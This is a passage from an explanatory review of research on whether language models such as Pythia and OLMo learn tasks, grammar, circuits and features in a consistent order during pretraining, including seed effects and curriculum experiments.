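The sharp drop in the lower half of the table matters more. For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-13B, the correlation falls from 0.72 with the 50% threshold to 0.09 when the threshold is half of each model's best score. The researchers explain that a weak model can reach a share of its own best score without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose accuracy never exceeds 4% reaches half of its best score at 2%. Relative thresholds also spread out the tasks that would otherwise tie for last place, which by itself would lower the correlation. Either way, the models become able to do tasks in a similar order, but they don't clearly complete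 a given fraction of their own learning in a similar order.

Size also seems to matter more than family in some comparisons. OLMo-2-1B's order correlates more strongly with Pythia-1.4B's (0.92) than with OLMo-2-13B's (0.72). Small models may learn in similar ways even from different text, or they may fail at the same tasks. Recalculating the correlations using only the tasks that both models eventually learn would help separate these explanations.

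### Do composite skills follow their parts?

The researchers also predicted that a model would learn a composite task no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both.

All three of the stronger exceptions involve finding a first letter. In the example given for the simple task, the model has to find the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while in the composite tasks it has to find the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore be harder than the step it is meant to represent. The researchers acknowledge that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks, and that a model may compute the answers differently.

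The test is lenient. A composite task passes if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts or never emerges, as usually happens with the twelve that end in reversed spelling. Composite tasks are also harder than their parts almost by definition, so they would tend to emerge later even if the model learned each task separately. A better test would add training text that teaches one part, such as forming "running" from "run", and check whether the model also learns to produce "RUNNING" sooner.

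### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

If related skills develop together, a model's internal representation of one task might help predict when it learns another. To test this, the researchers ran each task's prompts through a model, kept those it answered correctly, and averaged its activations at the last token. This gave one vector v per task. (For OLMo-2-13B, they used the outputs of selected attention heads instead.) They measured the similarity of two tasks as

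K(i, j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / (2σ²))

This similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. They then predicted each composite task's accuracy throughout training from the curves of the other tasks, weighted by these similarities. They excluded tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, leaving 26 composite tasks.

The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures how closely the predicted curve matches the shape of the real one, regardless of height. A predicted curve that was always half as high as the real one would score a perfect 1. The average error in accuracy, which does depend on height, ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points.

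When the researchers predicted composite tasks only from simple ones, this error rose by 13.5 points on average. For OLMo-2-13B, R² improved slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the error grew from 10 to 24 points. The simple tasks predicted the shape of the learning curve but not its height, so a model's progress on them isn't enough to predict how well it will do on composite tasks.

It is less clear how much the internal vectors contribute. The method predicted the curve for translating French into upper-case English almost perfectly in OLMo-2-7B (R² = 0.99), but the other tasks included translating Spanish into upper-case English. A person could have guessed from the task descriptions that these two curves would be similar. Comparing the method with predictions from those descriptions alone would show what the vectors add.

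### Fifty runs with different seeds

Differences between Pythia and OLMo could come from their designs, their training text or chance. The PolyPythias isolate the effect of chance because the runs at each size differ only in their seeds.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven tasks on these runs, using the codelength method from the earlier BERT study. Scores began to improve at around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. This was true of parts of speech and dependencies as well as named entities and sentiment, and the curves were similar across seeds. On these tasks, the models consistently learned syntax and semantics during the same period, with no clear gap between them.

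They also report that the probe scores of different model sizes have an average correlation of 0.99. This correlation is weaker evidence for a shared order than it appears, because they calculated it by joining the curves for all seven tasks end to end. Some tasks have higher scores than others in every model, and nearly all scores rise over time. These patterns would produce a high correlation even if the sizes learned the tasks in different orders between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

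Models trained with different seeds can agree because they have learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between such models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 as the models improved. They suspect that all the models initially gave the same wrong default answers.

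One study looked for phases of training in 50 runs using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts a sequence of measurements into a few underlying states. It measured statistics of the network's weights, such as their overall size and how much they vary. With five states, 48 of the 50 runs passed through the states in a single sequence without going back.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were exceptions. Long before their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply, they had entered one state too early and skipped another. They later returned to earlier states. A researcher who had only one of these runs could easily mistake its irregularities for a normal stage of learning.

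The timing of the states varied much more than their sequence.

| Model size | First change of state | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without the two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

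All ten 160M runs first changed state at the same checkpoint, while the first changes in the 410M runs differed by tens of thousands of steps. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the states separately for each size, so the first change at one size may not be the same event as the first change at another. The states also describe weights, so they don't show what a model has learned. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that connecting the states to what a model learns may require experiments that intervene during training.

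### Grammar scores that fall as well as rise

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues looked for a shared order before these studies, in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained four small GPT-2 models with different seeds, a larger GPT-2 and two versions of another transformer design. At each checkpoint, they listed a model's accuracy on each of the 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP, then correlated these lists between models. The lists were very similar across seeds by step 10,000. Lists from the two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 when the models were compared at equal prediction error. Changing the training text had more effect than changing the seed, but the effect shrank as training went on.

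One study using BLiMP concluded that language models learn grammar in a consistent order. However, it compared which constructions were easy or hard at a given level of overall performance, not when each was learned. Success or failure on some of the easiest and hardest constructions also has little to do with grammar. A unigram model, which uses only word frequency, gets seven types completely right and eight completely wrong, so any models that begin by favouring common words will find similar constructions easy and hard. This can't explain all of the agreement, because 5-gram models with similar average accuracy resembled the neural networks much less closely than the networks resembled each other.

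Learning curves for individual tests are less orderly. Choshen and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near chance on some tests and fell almost to zero on others. In one type of sentence pair, a model can get every item right by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself", without learning the grammar that the test is meant to measure. Networks did well on this test early, when their predictions resembled those of an n-gram model, and worse later.

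Later work has found similar irregularities:

- In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 with 124 million weights finished well below chance on some BLiMP types after 10 billion tokens. On one of them, accuracy rose early and then gradually declined.
- *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) tested 15 Pythia-style models, with three seeds at each of five sizes. For many constructions, accuracy first fell and then rose. The curves are averages over all 15 models, so an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation.
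- Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), whom *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* cites, describe syntactic learning curves in the title of *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* as "not uniform, but sometimes unruly".

Such curves make it hard to defend a single date for when a model learned a construction. Suppose accuracy on one construction is 85, 60, 40, 70 and 90% at five checkpoints. It exceeds 80% at the first checkpoint, then stays below 80% until the fifth. The construction could come first or last in the order, depending on which of these two checkpoints counts as the date of learning. If the first one counts, the order might repeat across models only because many of them go through the same misleading early success.

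Most of the models in these comparisons also use tokens made of words or word pieces, which could affect the order. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared such models with ones that read text character by character. In the subword models, progress in recognising real words was highly correlated with progress on more than half of BLiMP's grammatical phenomena, while the correlation was much weaker in the character models. A model that receives many words as single tokens may not need a separate stage for learning what counts as a word, so "words before grammar" could depend partly on the tokeniser.

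### The same mechanism in different heads

Similar scores could still come from different internal mechanisms. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined this in Pythia by looking for circuits, the small parts of a network sufficient for a particular task. To check a circuit, the researchers ran the network on a normal prompt but replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. They required the circuit to retain at least 80% of the network's performance.

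"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" (Tigges et al., 2024) examined four simple tasks, including subject–verb agreement and completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Models of different sizes generally learned each task after a similar number of tokens. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the attention heads used for these tasks also formed at similar times. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the correct name into the answer appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

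The absolute timing repeats as well as the order, but only within the Pythia family. These models were trained on the same text in the same order, so they are unusually likely to learn things at the same time. Even so, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned the name task more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them, which would explain why model size makes so little difference. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give a similar account, in which the order depends on the strength of patterns in the text. If Tigges and colleagues are right, the timing should shift in a family trained on different text, but an experiment with only Pythia can't test this.

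The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, which continues sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday", stopped doing so late in training as a head in a higher layer took over. The network still performed the tasks, and the overall method for the name task stayed the same. Dating that ability by the head that performed it at the end of training would have given too late a date. Crosscoders can cause a similar error when they split one lasting feature into several short-lived ones.

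### Changing the order of the text

If the training text determines the order of learning, presenting the text in a different sequence might change that order. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on the same 2,048-token passages in four sequences. One was random, and the others sorted the passages by the age at which people learn the words in them, by word frequency or by the variety of their verbs.

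They fitted one hidden Markov model to the 14M runs with all four sequences, again using statistics of the weights and five states. The runs passed through the same states but spent different amounts of time in them. Sorting by word frequency kept runs longer in one of the middle states, and the other two kinds of sorting kept them longer in the next state.

Elgaar and Amiri conclude that reordering text changes how long models spend in shared phases but doesn't create new ones. This is consistent with a stable order and variable timing, but it is weak evidence about what the models learned. All the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which could move the weights through similar phases whatever the text contained. Elgaar and Amiri also chose the number of phases in advance, and five broad phases could hide many changes in the order of individual skills.

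The order of the training data affected some skills. Sorting by verb variety raised final accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average compared with random order, but there was no benefit at 410 million weights. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. These differences were measured at the end of training, so they don't show whether the models learned the constructions in a different order.

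Sorting the text also changed when the models saw different kinds of writing. Ordering it by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages late, so any effect could come from the kind of writing rather than word frequency. A cleaner experiment would shuffle the text normally but hold back one construction, such as sentences with "let alone", until halfway through training. Researchers could then check whether the features for that construction form later and whether features that depend on it are also delayed.

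### Do individual features repeat their order?

Models that learn tasks in the same order may still learn features in different orders, since two networks can perform the same task with different features. The dictionary results from Ge et al., Bayazit et al. and Stecher et al. come from one pretraining run of each model. Ge et al. found the turning point near step 1,000 in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, but they didn't test whether either model would develop its features in the same order from a different seed.

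Researchers could run this test on the PolyPythias by fitting a crosscoder to each of the ten 160M runs and matching features by the tokens on which they are active, since directions differ between seeds. They could then calculate the rank correlation between the features' peak dates in each pair of runs. They should report this separately for features that peak in the middle of training, because a few very early and very late features could produce a high correlation even if the order of the rest varied.

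Knowing how well peak dates agree across seeds would also help interpret the correlation of 0.31 that Ge and colleagues found between a feature's complexity and its peak date. If chance strongly affects the dates, this correlation will be low even if complexity matters a great deal. If peak dates from different seeds correlate at 0.5, then under the usual assumptions about measurement error, complexity would correlate at about 0.31/√0.5 = 0.44 with a feature's average date over many runs. If the dates correlated at 0.9, the corrected value would be only 0.33, and most of the variation in peak dates would need another explanation.
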